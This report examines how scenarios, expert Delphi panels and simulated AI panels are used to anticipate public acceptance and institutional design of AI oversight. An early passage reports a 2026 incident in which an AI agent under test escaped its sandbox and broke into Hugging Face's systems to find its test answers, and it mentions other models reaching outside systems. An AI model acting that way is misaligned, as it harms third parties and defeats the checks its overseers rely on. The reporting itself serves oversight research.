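# Scenario methods for forecasting public acceptance and institutional design of AI oversight

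## What AI oversight infrastructure is, and what a scenario is

AI oversight infrastructure is the set of organisations, rules and technical systems that developers, auditors and governments use to monitor and check artificial intelligence and, if necessary, stop its development or use. Much of it is new, and some of it has not been put into practice. Governments, think tanks and researchers therefore use scenarios, coherent accounts of contrasting possible futures, to explore what form oversight might take, who would run it and whether the public would accept it. The method dates from the 1950s, when it was used for military planning and public policy. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell began to adapt it for business in the second half of the 1960s. People who use the method gather experts' judgements, choose a few uncertain drivers (factors that shape the future under study,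 such as public support or international cooperation) and combine contrasting outcomes of those drivers into a small set of futures.

### The parts of oversight

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of its test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. The developer's own monitoring is the check closest to such an event, and it consists of logs, automatic alarms and the staff who read them. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, this case apparently prompted Anthropic to review its own past test runs, where it found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems. Developers hold the logs, so they are best placed to find such incidents. But Anthropic seems to have searched only after a competitor's accident, and without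 outside rules a company decides for itself how thoroughly to search.

Outside evaluators test a model themselves, while outside auditors check whether a company follows its stated controls. In September 2026, President Trump and nearly two dozen technology executives signed a non-binding accord endorsing such audits, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Bloomberg). Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since promised to hire their own external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

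Incident reporting gives others access to what developers know. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and European Commission guidance directs those reports to a secure platform named EU SEND. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Individuals can also report violations, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), through a complaints tool that requires them to identify themselves or a separate whistleblower tool that lets engineers and contractors report anonymously.

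The regulator in this example is the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, while national authorities handle most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them it asked about independent evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market, so it depends on the other parts of the system for much of what it knows. People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes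 Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission also plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of December. People disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during testing, before a model reaches the market.

International checks on compliance are the least developed part of AI oversight infrastructure. OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, hosts the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, under which developers of advanced AI can voluntarily report how they reduce risk. Such disclosure is a much weaker check than inspection. Stronger international checks exist only in scenarios. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a 2025 exercise by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a hypothetical binding agreement among at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and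 the EU, to restrict the most powerful models.

These examples all leave open who should oversee AI, what powers the overseers should have, who should pay them and whom they should answer to. Those four choices make up institutional design.

### Trust, use, support and acceptance

Whether the public will accept an oversight arrangement is a narrow question, and evidence about trust in AI or use of AI can easily be mistaken for an answer to it. Trust in AI is a belief that AI systems will do what they should. Use of AI is behaviour, and people use many things they do not trust, sometimes because an employer has bought them. One third of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025, but that figure by itself does not show how much confidence they had in it.

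Acceptance of oversight is a willingness to live with a particular arrangement after experiencing its drawbacks. It differs from support in principle, which is agreement with a general idea. The Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cites, in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails, measures support in principle.

AI oversight reduces privacy, causes delays and costs money. To monitor how people use a model, a person or program must read what they type. Testing before release delays products that some customers want. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software firm Veeam, told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until a company can prove compliance may hurt the company more than a fine. Firms, customers or taxpayers will also have to pay auditors and inspectors. A poll question that mentions none of these drawbacks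 cannot show how many supporters would still favor oversight if it did.

These attitudes can move in opposite directions. Distrust of AI may raise support for oversight, though a distrustful person may trust the overseer no more than the AI. The Centre for Future Generations sensibly separated two of these attitudes when it listed possible drivers. It defined "public backlash" as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and "quick AI uptake" as more than a billion people using AI every week. Both could be true in the same year, and neither measures acceptance of oversight. Someone who wants AI stopped may still object to a government agency reading chat logs.

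### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states how likely an outcome is, or what value some quantity will take, and can be checked against later events. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives the example of five prominent forecasters whose median forecast in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. Wack, who had led scenario work at Shell, thought forecasters were often right. He argued that their methods work while the future resembles the present but fail at major changes, when a firm most needs them.

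A scenario describes one way in which things could go and normally carries no probability. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford adopts a working definition by the futures researchers Matthew Spaniol and Nicholas Rowland, in which a scenario is set in the future, refers to outside forces, takes the form of a plausible story, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. For example, "There is a 20% chance of a binding AI treaty by 2030" is a forecast, while a scenario might describe how an accident leads to a treaty, which then loses public support as inspections slow down useful products. The same set would normally include other scenarios in which there is no treaty or the treaty keeps its public support. A single scenario can't be marked right or wrong in the way the 1982 growth forecasts could, so its value depends on whether it improves the judgement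 and decisions of the people who use it.

Forecasters use scenarios to study AI oversight partly because there are few past cases to count. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that historical evidence on many AI risks is limited, that models change quickly, and that behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. Insurers can price fire risk from long records of house fires, but nobody has a comparable record of AI regulators that succeeded or failed.

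The institutions are also still being set up, so an analyst who asks how well "the regulator" will perform must first specify which regulator. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

Public opinion and oversight can influence each other. The White House accord came amid public anxiety about rogue agents, weeks before an election. Oversight can also change opinion, since a reporting rule that works will reveal more accidents, which may reassure people or frighten them. A forecaster needs some idea of how strong each effect is to quantify this feedback loop, whereas a scenario writer can explore both reactions without it.

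Interest has grown accordingly. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found 59 computing papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those 21 were published in 2022 or later.

### Three questions about the future

The word "scenario" covers several kinds of work. Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenario studies by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", exploratory scenarios "what can happen?", and normative scenarios "how can a specific target be reached?" Each category has two types, which FoAM, a network of art and research studios, lists in its summary of the scheme. Applied to AI oversight, they lead to questions like these:

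| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | How many AI developers will the EU fine by the end of 2028? |
| Predictive | What-if | How many, if a serious accident happens first? |
| Exploratory | External | How might public opinion and US–China relations develop, whatever the regulator does? |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What could follow if the regulator orders a leading model off the market? |
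| Normative | Preserving | How could existing agencies get every leading developer audited? |
| Normative | Transforming | What new institutions would a verified international limit on AI training need? |

Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that they use "scenario" broadly. They include predictive work because many practitioners do, although Herman Kahn, who pioneered scenarios in the United States, would not have called it a scenario. The AI exercises are mostly exploratory, and the Centre for Future Generations states that its scenarios are not predictive. Readers sometimes miss this distinction, since a vivid exploratory story with dates is easy to mistake for a forecast, and a story about a desirable future can seem to describe a likely one.

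### From Shell to Global Business Network

Kahn wrote his early war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s, and Gaston Berger developed a French school at about the same time. The corporate version began at Shell in 1965, when the company asked one of its veterans, Ted Newland, to think about the long term. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, tried crossing two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of France's oil market, to get four futures. He later wrote that this produced obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. He and Newland then considered what oil producers, consumers and companies would each want to do, and their scenarios described a shift of power to the producing countries before the 1973 embargo made it obvious. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, present Shell's scenario work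 as a success, but both once worked for Shell, and even they record that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s and that the practice was nearly shut down at least three times. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a less admiring history based on Shell's scenario archives, argues that fear of regulation helped to make scenarios attractive to Shell, and that the company used them to persuade governments and the public of its lasting role. An AI developer that sponsors scenarios about AI regulation would have a similar interest in their content.

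Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network in California in 1987 and promoted the matrix there, a grid of four scenarios made by crossing two drivers. Wilkinson and Kupers insist that such grids were never core to Shell's practice. The grids spread because they are easy to use. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* notes that novice facilitators can run the process, but that it tends to produce useful caricatures of the present and few radical surprises. The matrix, which many people take for the Shell method, is close to the format that Wack tried in France and found of little help.

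### The usual steps

Guides divide the work differently. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, has its users map the key variables and their relationships before they scan for trends. Most versions contain these steps in some form:

1. **Question.** The organisers settle the topic, the time horizon and the decision that the scenarios should inform.
2. **Experts.** They collect judgements by workshop, by survey or by Delphi, a procedure of anonymous rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own.
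3. **Drivers.** From a long list they select the critical uncertainties, the drivers that matter most and are hardest to call. The Centre for Future Generations, which selected for relevance to decisions and for causal independence, cut 25 candidates to nine.
4. **Combination.** Two drivers give a matrix of four scenarios. Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations, so the Centre struck out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest, an approach that the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 share.
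5. **Narrative.** Writers turn each surviving combination into a story with actors, causes and a sequence of events.
6. **Use.** Policymakers check how a policy would perform in each scenario, work back from a future they want, or choose signposts, observable events that show which scenario the world is moving towards. Companies often stall here: according to the magazine strategy+business, most find it hard to base real decisions on the stories they have imagined.

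In practice the steps overlap. The Centre for Future Generations revised its scenarios over several rounds of feedback between August 2024 and April 2025, and kept updating them as AI developed. One of its original 25 candidate uncertainties, the result of the November 2024 US presidential election, was resolved during the project.

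## Choosing experts and collecting their judgements

People who write scenarios about AI oversight rely heavily on expert opinion because there are so few past cases to study. Workshops, surveys and Delphi studies each lose different information when they combine individual views into a group result.

### Workshops, surveys and Delphi

At a workshop, a facilitator asks a small group open questions, such as who would hold power in a given future and what might bring that future about. Participants hear each other's reasons and build on them, which suits writing stories. They talk until they agree, or they vote, and staff write up the result. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, warn that a majority or a dominant individual can settle the outcome, and that organisers rarely document dissent. Readers of the finished scenario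 then can't tell whether every participant believed it.

In a survey, experts answer fixed questions once and alone. Organisers can reach hundreds of people, and the experts can't influence each other's answers. But organisers usually report an average or a percentage, which hides how much the experts disagreed. If the mean estimate for a binding AI treaty by 2030 is 20%, everyone may have said 20%, or a fifth of the panel may think a treaty is certain while the rest think it impossible. A split that wide could provide the basis for two good scenarios.

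In Delphi, a method RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately but share their reasons. They explain their estimates in writing, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary before the next round. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts between September and November 2025 to judge 24 AI risks, including who was responsible for dealing with each. Before the second and third rounds, participants received histograms of the panel's ratings and anonymized written comments. The researchers declared consensus on a responsibility rating only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% equaled the median. For most risks, the panel assigned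 high or primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a category that included governments, regulators and standards bodies.

That result is of limited use for institutional design because it puts regulators and standards bodies in the same category, so it can't help someone choose between them. The responsibility score also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about these separately. They also think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, in which case more rounds and better data may not resolve it.

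### The CEPS workshop

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, used a two-day workshop to explore how AI might change European innovation and work by 2045. The workshop's subject was wider than oversight, but global governance of AI was one of its four drivers. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller et al., 2025) describes each step in enough detail for outsiders to follow.

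CEPS researchers chose the four drivers through desk research. Two concerned the wider world: whether countries coordinate AI governance or go separate ways, and whether markets or governments direct AI research. The other two concerned work: whether AI capabilities grow exponentially or level off, and whether AI mostly replaces workers or assists them. Crossing each pair gave two grids of four futures, and the researchers wrote a short sketch of each future. They then invited people whose backgrounds matched the drivers. Fifteen outsiders, from organisations including the OECD, LinkedIn and KPMG, joined six experts from CEPS.

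On the first day, one group worked on the global futures and the other on the workplace futures. Facilitators asked participants to fill out the sketches by writing headlines from 2045, and prompted them to consider how people would make decisions and what norms and standards would apply to AI. The groups then reviewed each other's work, putting blue dots on details that followed logically from the drivers and red dots on apparent fallacies.

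The review changed some of the content. The global group had first imagined weak states and standards led by technology companies in the future with coordinated governance and market-led research. After the review, it added a version in which coordination strengthens governments and they enforce the rules. Reviewers also doubted that social credit scoring was a distinctive feature of coordinated governance with government-led research, but the group kept it as a likely product of powerful states with advanced technology.

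At the end of the day, participants voted on which global and workplace futures belonged together. They considered which workplace future would most likely follow from each global one, and which global future would most likely have led to each workplace one. They thought alone first, then talked in pairs and small groups, and moderators counted the votes without further debate. Most participants linked market-led research with exponential progress and automation, and government-led research with slower progress and AI that assists workers. A minority thought that governments could also achieve exponential progress if they pooled their resources.

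The vote left global governance unassigned, so CEPS staff met after the first day to assign it. They paired coordinated governance with rapid automation and fragmented governance with the gentler future. The reverse seemed more straightforward to them, but they wanted to avoid presenting one dystopia and one utopia.

On the second day, two mixed groups each took one of the resulting futures and worked back from 2045 to policies that could make the most of it. Participants found this backcasting difficult because they had to work within a future they had not chosen. The group with coordinated governance and rapid automation kept returning to universal basic income and who could credibly run it, since people might trust governments less than companies. It judged tax incentives for training relatively easy and the redistribution of productivity gains hard and slow. The group with fragmented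 governance and slower progress proposed centrally governed computing capacity and regular evaluation of AI in public services. It also suggested publicising successes in fields such as health diagnostics to win public trust in AI itself.

### What the organisers settled in advance

CEPS staff had determined much of this outcome before the experts contributed. Public acceptance of AI or of its oversight was not among the four drivers, so none of the grids could be based on it. Participants gave the public a weak role in most of the global futures. It's hard to know whether they expected that or whether the grid limited the role they could give the public.

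The vote may also partly reflect the staff's assumptions. Aires Gomes and colleagues write that participants expected fast innovation in the coordinated, market-led future "based on the directions provided". If the directions already linked markets with fast innovation, a later vote that links them is weak evidence for the connection.

One of the study's conclusions was already in its premises. Staff gave the rapid-automation group a scenario in which policymakers "struggle to keep pace with the speed of change". The study concludes that in this future coordinated rules could not, on their own, offset job losses at the speed of exponential change. Participants legitimately used the scenario to explore what such a failure would involve, but the failure was an assumption they were given rather than something they discovered.

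Reversing the governance pairing also had a drawback, because nobody worked back from a future with coordinated governance and slower AI progress, which is arguably what many supporters of international AI oversight hope for. CEPS deserves credit for publishing these choices, since readers could not otherwise have taken them into account.

### A Delphi on governing AGI

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, ran a Delphi that dealt directly with institutional design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can act autonomously and solve novel problems at least as well as people. According to its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the team first submitted 22 questions to 55 leading experts. But according to an earlier presentation, its *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), the team interviewed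 about 25 people and "documented another 30", apparently from public statements. The team used this material to draw up 41 possible requirements for AGI governance and five global models for a broader panel to rate.

The team used a Real-Time Delphi, which has no fixed rounds. Participants could return to the online questionnaire as often as they liked between 15 November and 31 December 2023, read other people's comments and edit their own answers. People from 65 countries signed in, 338 in all, and 229 of them answered at least one question. Between 179 and 190 rated the likely effectiveness of each governance model:

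| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body working with narrow AI systems | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| UN AGI agency, with some functions at other international bodies | 47% | 29% | 25% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Most powerful AI chips in internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

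The Millennium Project's summary reports only the share of high ratings. By that measure, the supervised chip centres and the two-division UN agency look equally promising, but the chip centres received many more low ratings. Scenario writers need the low ratings too, because an institution that divides opinion calls for a different scenario from one that people are lukewarm about. The project recruited the panel through its own branches and contacts, so the gaps between neighbouring models are too small to support a ranking.

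Participants agreed more about individual rules. Three quarters gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off switch. Fewer gave such a score to unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties (47%) or to a requirement that users log their AGI use (33%). One participant objected that logs would invite privacy violations. The recommendations nevertheless include user logs twice, as well as continuous auditing by software embedded in the AGI, which only 29% had rated so highly. Saeri and colleagues' strict test for consensus would have made the choice of recommendations easier to judge.

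The wording also favoured a UN AGI agency. Several questions asked what such an agency should require, so participants who rejected the idea had to say so in the comments or wait for the questions on governance models. One participant admitted to giving an item a top score partly to make discussion of it more likely. The team asked whether the governance models would be effective, but not whether the public would accept them.

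### Biases and their remedies

*Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews research on cognitive biases and identifies where they enter foresight. These biases had been studied less in foresight than in forecasting. They include anchoring, overconfidence and the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. Good evidence on remedies is scarce, partly because researchers can seldom compare a foresight study with what later happened. *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for an exercise on the medical device industry.

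Who is invited and who agrees to take part can both bias a panel. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through the two channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. They suspect that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk worry about it more than their colleagues do. The CEPS participant list includes staffing and technology companies but no trade union, although participants expected unions to be among the main actors limiting inequality. Panels also draw on the same few organisations. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had a representative at the CEPS workshop and, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), helped fund the first phase of the AGI study.

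Researchers usually address unbalanced panels by recruiting through several routes and publishing who took part. Saeri and colleagues added a public self-nomination form and set minimum requirements for experience or research. Their panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members still came from Europe or North America, and they suggest reweighting the sample in future. Even a balanced panel of AI experts would be a poor guide to whether other people will accept an oversight arrangement.

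Anchoring occurs when people stay too close to the first figure or description they see. The CEPS sketches carried this risk, which organisers can reduce by collecting participants' own drivers before showing them any. Saeri and colleagues described one of their scenarios only as governments and organisations making "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", because a specific budget might have anchored the answers. However, different experts may have imagined different policies as a result. The researchers also pre-filled participants' earlier answers in later rounds, which saved time but may have encouraged people to leave those answers unchanged.

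Delphi counters deference to senior people by keeping experts anonymous. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) recommends Delphi or the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then estimate again in private. Neither method forces a consensus. Anonymity hides rank but not the majority view, which a histogram shows clearly. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* treats both the bandwagon effect and its opposite, clinging to first beliefs, as dangers of the feedback rounds. Neither of the AI Delphis compared its results with those of an open discussion, so they don't show how much anonymity helped.

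Colleagues who share professional assumptions may not notice them. The exchange between the two CEPS groups is some evidence that outside review helps, because it led participants to refine or substantially change several scenarios. But it could not expose assumptions that both groups had accepted, such as the choice of drivers. For deeper disagreements, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their dispute, but they have not tried it with this panel.

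Overconfidence outside one's own field is the hardest of these biases to correct. Saeri and colleagues let experts rate the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. This restriction probably affected the results. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. The gap doesn't show which group was right, and specialists have biases of their own. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction) did. Adding superforecasters to a panel would be a sensible check. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw them as a partial substitute for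 subject experts, who are scarce.

### Panels simulated by AI

Participants in the same workshop considered simulating experts with a language model as a cheaper substitute. Ross and Ross took this idea furthest. They had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. They told the characters to argue and not to converge too quickly, but required one agreed answer on every item.

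The simulated panel chose 15 drivers with three possible states each, then scored how far each state of one driver would help or hinder each state of every other. Few human experts would complete all 1,890 scores, which explains much of the appeal of simulating them. Ross and Ross fed the scores into a version of cross-impact balance, a method for finding combinations of outcomes that support one another, and ran it 10,000 times to generate possible pathways. The model then played ten stakeholders, including industry and civil society, who settled on one pathway, and then three modelling specialists, who turned that pathway into numbers. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the stated reason for a score.

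Ross and Ross showed that the procedure works from start to finish and leaves a much fuller record than most workshops do. They did not compare the results with those of a human panel, so we don't know whether German energy experts would have produced similar or better scenarios. The way the simulated experts handled public acceptance gives some reason for doubt. They let it change between periods partly by chance, and in the chosen pathway it falls after 2045 independently of the other drivers. Human participants might have asked why people changed their minds.

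Lorenz and Fritz provide better evidence that simulated panels can be accurate. They asked panels of five AI characters to estimate how well various AI agents had performed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. With two leading models, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual results. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation turned negative when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the panels were using that information. In three earlier studies, simulated panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities. The two diverged most on long-range and open-ended questions, where every panel was least certain, and questions about the future of AI oversight are mostly of that kind.

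Even an accurate simulated panel may contain very little independent judgement. Averaging five experts helps because their mistakes partly cancel, and this works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of three characters, all run on one model, in checking factual claims. The correlations between pairs of characters were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86, an average of about 0.67. For *n* panellists whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent panellists is

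*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five panellists whose errors have a correlation of 0.67 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Using different models should help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models acting as judges, which would make five of them worth about 2.6. Ross and Ross mention the option of a "council" of different AI models but did not use one. These figures come from checking and grading tasks, so they are only a rough guide to scenario work. Human experts who have read the same papers also share errors, so a fair test would measure error correlation among both humans and models.

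Evidence is mixed on whether having a model play an expert character helps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites work in which expert characters improved a model's output. But in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), answers depended more on the underlying model than on the character it was playing. The researchers also simulated debates over 336 items on which two human experts had initially disagreed. The debates matched the experts' eventual consensus in 47.6% of cases with characters and 52.1% without.

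Organisers have reason to be cautious about simulating the public in the same way. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that prompts varying age, gender and student status made little difference to the answers. Collecting more answers therefore amounted to questioning one system repeatedly. A newer model may give better estimates, but it will still be one source, however many people it simulates.

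AI can assist a panel without replacing it. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes a method in which AI summarises evidence from sources that a human facilitator has approved, and a small group of senior experts makes the judgements. Organisers could also use a simulated panel to look for gaps in their list of drivers before inviting experts. Ross and Ross's simulated experts included public acceptance among their 15 drivers, while the CEPS staff left it out of their four drivers.

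## Building four scenarios from two contrasting drivers

Experts usually suggest far more drivers than anyone can turn into scenarios. The most common way to cut the list is to keep two and build a scenario matrix, in which each driver becomes an axis between two contrasting outcomes. According to *The current state of scenario development* (2007), consultants and organisations were by then using the matrix by default for all their scenario work. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the standard method in many fields.

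### From a list of drivers to four corners

In a short guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), team members rate each driver from 1 to 5 for impact (how many people it would affect and how deeply) and for certainty (how far the team agrees about what the driver will do). They pick two drivers that have high impact and low certainty and don't depend on each other. They name two opposite outcomes for each driver and describe the four combinations. In UNDP's example, fast adoption of technology in a cohesive society produces inclusive digital growth, while fast adoption in a divided society produces technology elites and marginalised communities. Finally, writers turn each combination into a narrative, bringing back some of the drivers left out earlier.

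The instruction to measure uncertainty by disagreement works well only if the team is diverse. A panel of AI specialists who all expect the public to tolerate monitoring would rate public acceptance as certain and drop it as a driver. UNDP also treats a driver's effects on other drivers as a sign of high impact, yet it wants the final two drivers to be independent. The drivers with the highest scores may therefore be the least independent of each other.

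George Wright and George Cairns set out a longer version in 2011, which *N-factorial scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces. The group first sorts its drivers into clusters and describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. It ranks the clusters only after that, so it knows what each possible axis would look like before choosing. If the group finds one of the four corners implausible, Wright and Cairns say that the two factors are not independent and that the group should merge them and take another factor from its ranking.

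A single word in the instructions may change how extreme the ends of an axis are. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 graduates diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths and house prices, then asked for a high and a low future value of each. They asked some participants for "surprising" values and others for "plausible" or "probable" ones. For the median UK house price, then about £264,000, the average gap between high and low was at least £174,000 in the "surprising" groups and about £100,000 or less in the "plausible" groups. "Plausible" gave a slightly wider range than "probable" for house prices and no reliable difference for deaths. Scenario teams normally look for extreme but plausible outcomes, so their axes may be shorter than they intend. The participants were not experts in either subject, and a wider range isn't always more useful. Still, a team could easily ask what a surprising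 level of public acceptance would look like.

### Four futures for generative AI

In *The future effects of generative AI on relationships in society*, a master's thesis that looks 20 to 30 years ahead in the Netherlands, Janssen (2024) applied the method to a subject close to AI oversight. She wrote the thesis at the Netherlands Study Centre for Technology Trends, which specialises in futures studies. One of her axes runs from low to high acceptance of generative AI itself, rather than of its oversight, and the other runs from light to heavy regulation.

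Heavy regulation and high acceptance produce "human-centered generative AI". People like the technology and want the government to make it safe. Independent third parties audit models for bias, and developers may have to report their own test results. A new regulatory body monitors AI systems, might have to approve them before use, and can impose fines or take legal action. Citizens can raise concerns through feedback channels. This is the most complete oversight system of the four, but companies have to pay for compliance staff, innovation slows, and some foreign products never reach Dutch users. Janssen expects large technology companies to lobby against the rules.

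With heavy regulation and low acceptance, the government tries to limit the use of AI. Monitoring focuses on tracing AI output through watermarks, records of where content came from and authentication checks. Individuals add to this oversight by suing companies that can't explain an automated decision. Some companies consider leaving, and the government may offer grants or tax incentives for AI in fields such as healthcare. Janssen assumes that past failures with AI have left citizens distrustful of the government, so the overseer has to rebuild trust while enforcing strict rules.

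Light regulation and high acceptance lead to "uninhibited development". EU rules still apply, but the Dutch government adds none of its own. Companies largely monitor themselves through certification programmes and codes of conduct, and they write contracts that shift liability to others. Outside pressure comes from petitions and boycotts. Janssen writes that cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm and wrongly accused around 26,000 people of fraud, could become more frequent.

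When regulation is light and acceptance is low, few people want AI products, companies move elsewhere and the government relies on existing laws. Nobody sets up dedicated monitoring, and citizens' worries reach officials mainly through local meetings. Janssen calls this future "indifference", which describes the government better than the public, since citizens in this scenario distrust AI, feel abandoned and may protest.

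Janssen developed some of the four futures less fully because she thought they were less helpful for finding the best possible future. She discussed the government, companies and citizens separately only in the two high-acceptance futures. Her main recommendation, an independent body that approves, audits and fines, comes from the "human-centered" future. She did not examine how such a body would fare in the other three, for example where the public distrusts the government that created it. Her matrix was also poorly suited to that test, since one axis already fixes how heavy regulation is. A team that wants to compare designs for a regulator needs axes that the regulator doesn't control.

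Janssen based her choice of axes on her reading of the literature. She found three obstacles to regulating generative AI: companies know more about it than governments do, its workings are opaque, and responsibility for harm is hard to assign. For acceptance, she drew on research about trust, anxiety and AI literacy. This is reasonable evidence that both drivers matter and are hard to predict, but it doesn't show that they matter most, because she did not rank them against other candidates. For instance, she assumed that AI progress would stay rapid, so its pace never became an axis. AI experts discussed the scenarios at one workshop and futures specialists at one presentation, both in the final phase of the project. Janssen acknowledges that earlier feedback might have let her test her thinking with more experts, and that with more time she would have compared other methods.

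### Axes that run from bad to good

The OECD used a different kind of matrix in October 2024, when its Global Strategy Group spent a day and a half on the future of AI governance. Participants included member and non-member countries and representatives of business and trade unions (OECD, 2024). Scenarios from the OECD's expert group on AI futures were a key input, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025).

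In the OECD (2024) scenarios, one axis was how far global governance prioritises safety and responsibility, and the other was how far it prioritises inclusion and access. The OECD described one scenario as ideal, two as "suboptimal" and one as the worst case. Almost everyone would want more of both qualities, so this ranking follows from the axes, whatever the stories contain. Janssen's axes are more informative because heavy regulation can protect people or obstruct them, and a reader has to read each scenario to find out which.

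The OECD's grid also doesn't examine whether safety and access compete. Its two suboptimal scenarios imply that they do, because in each one governments put one aim first at the expense of the other. The aims might well compete, since tight control of a powerful model makes misuse harder but can shut out poorer countries. If so, the ideal scenario will be the hardest to reach, and governments need to discuss how much access they would give up for how much safety. If the aims don't compete, it's unclear why anyone would settle for a suboptimal scenario.

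Such a matrix arguably suits a meeting where governments are trying to agree on what they want, and the OECD said that the matrix guided its scenarios without limiting them. But axes with drawbacks at both ends, such as one from tightly held to freely available models, would have been better for exploring what could happen.

### Why the axes should be close to independent

The four boxes in a matrix are the same size even if the four futures are not equally likely. If the two drivers tend to move together, two of the boxes contain most of the probability.

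A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Treat each driver as a yes-or-no outcome, and let *p* be the probability of high acceptance and *q* the probability of heavy regulation. Their correlation, *r*, is 0 if the two are unrelated, positive if they tend to occur together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. For independent drivers, the probability of both is *pq*. For drivers with correlation *r*, it is

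*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The other corners follow by subtraction. High acceptance with light regulation, for example, has probability *p* minus the result above.

Suppose that *p* and *q* are both 0.5. The square root is then 0.25, and a correlation of 0.6 raises the probability of both from 0.25 to 0.40. That leaves 0.10 for high acceptance with light regulation, 0.10 for low acceptance with heavy regulation, and 0.40 for neither. A correlation of −0.6 reverses the pattern:

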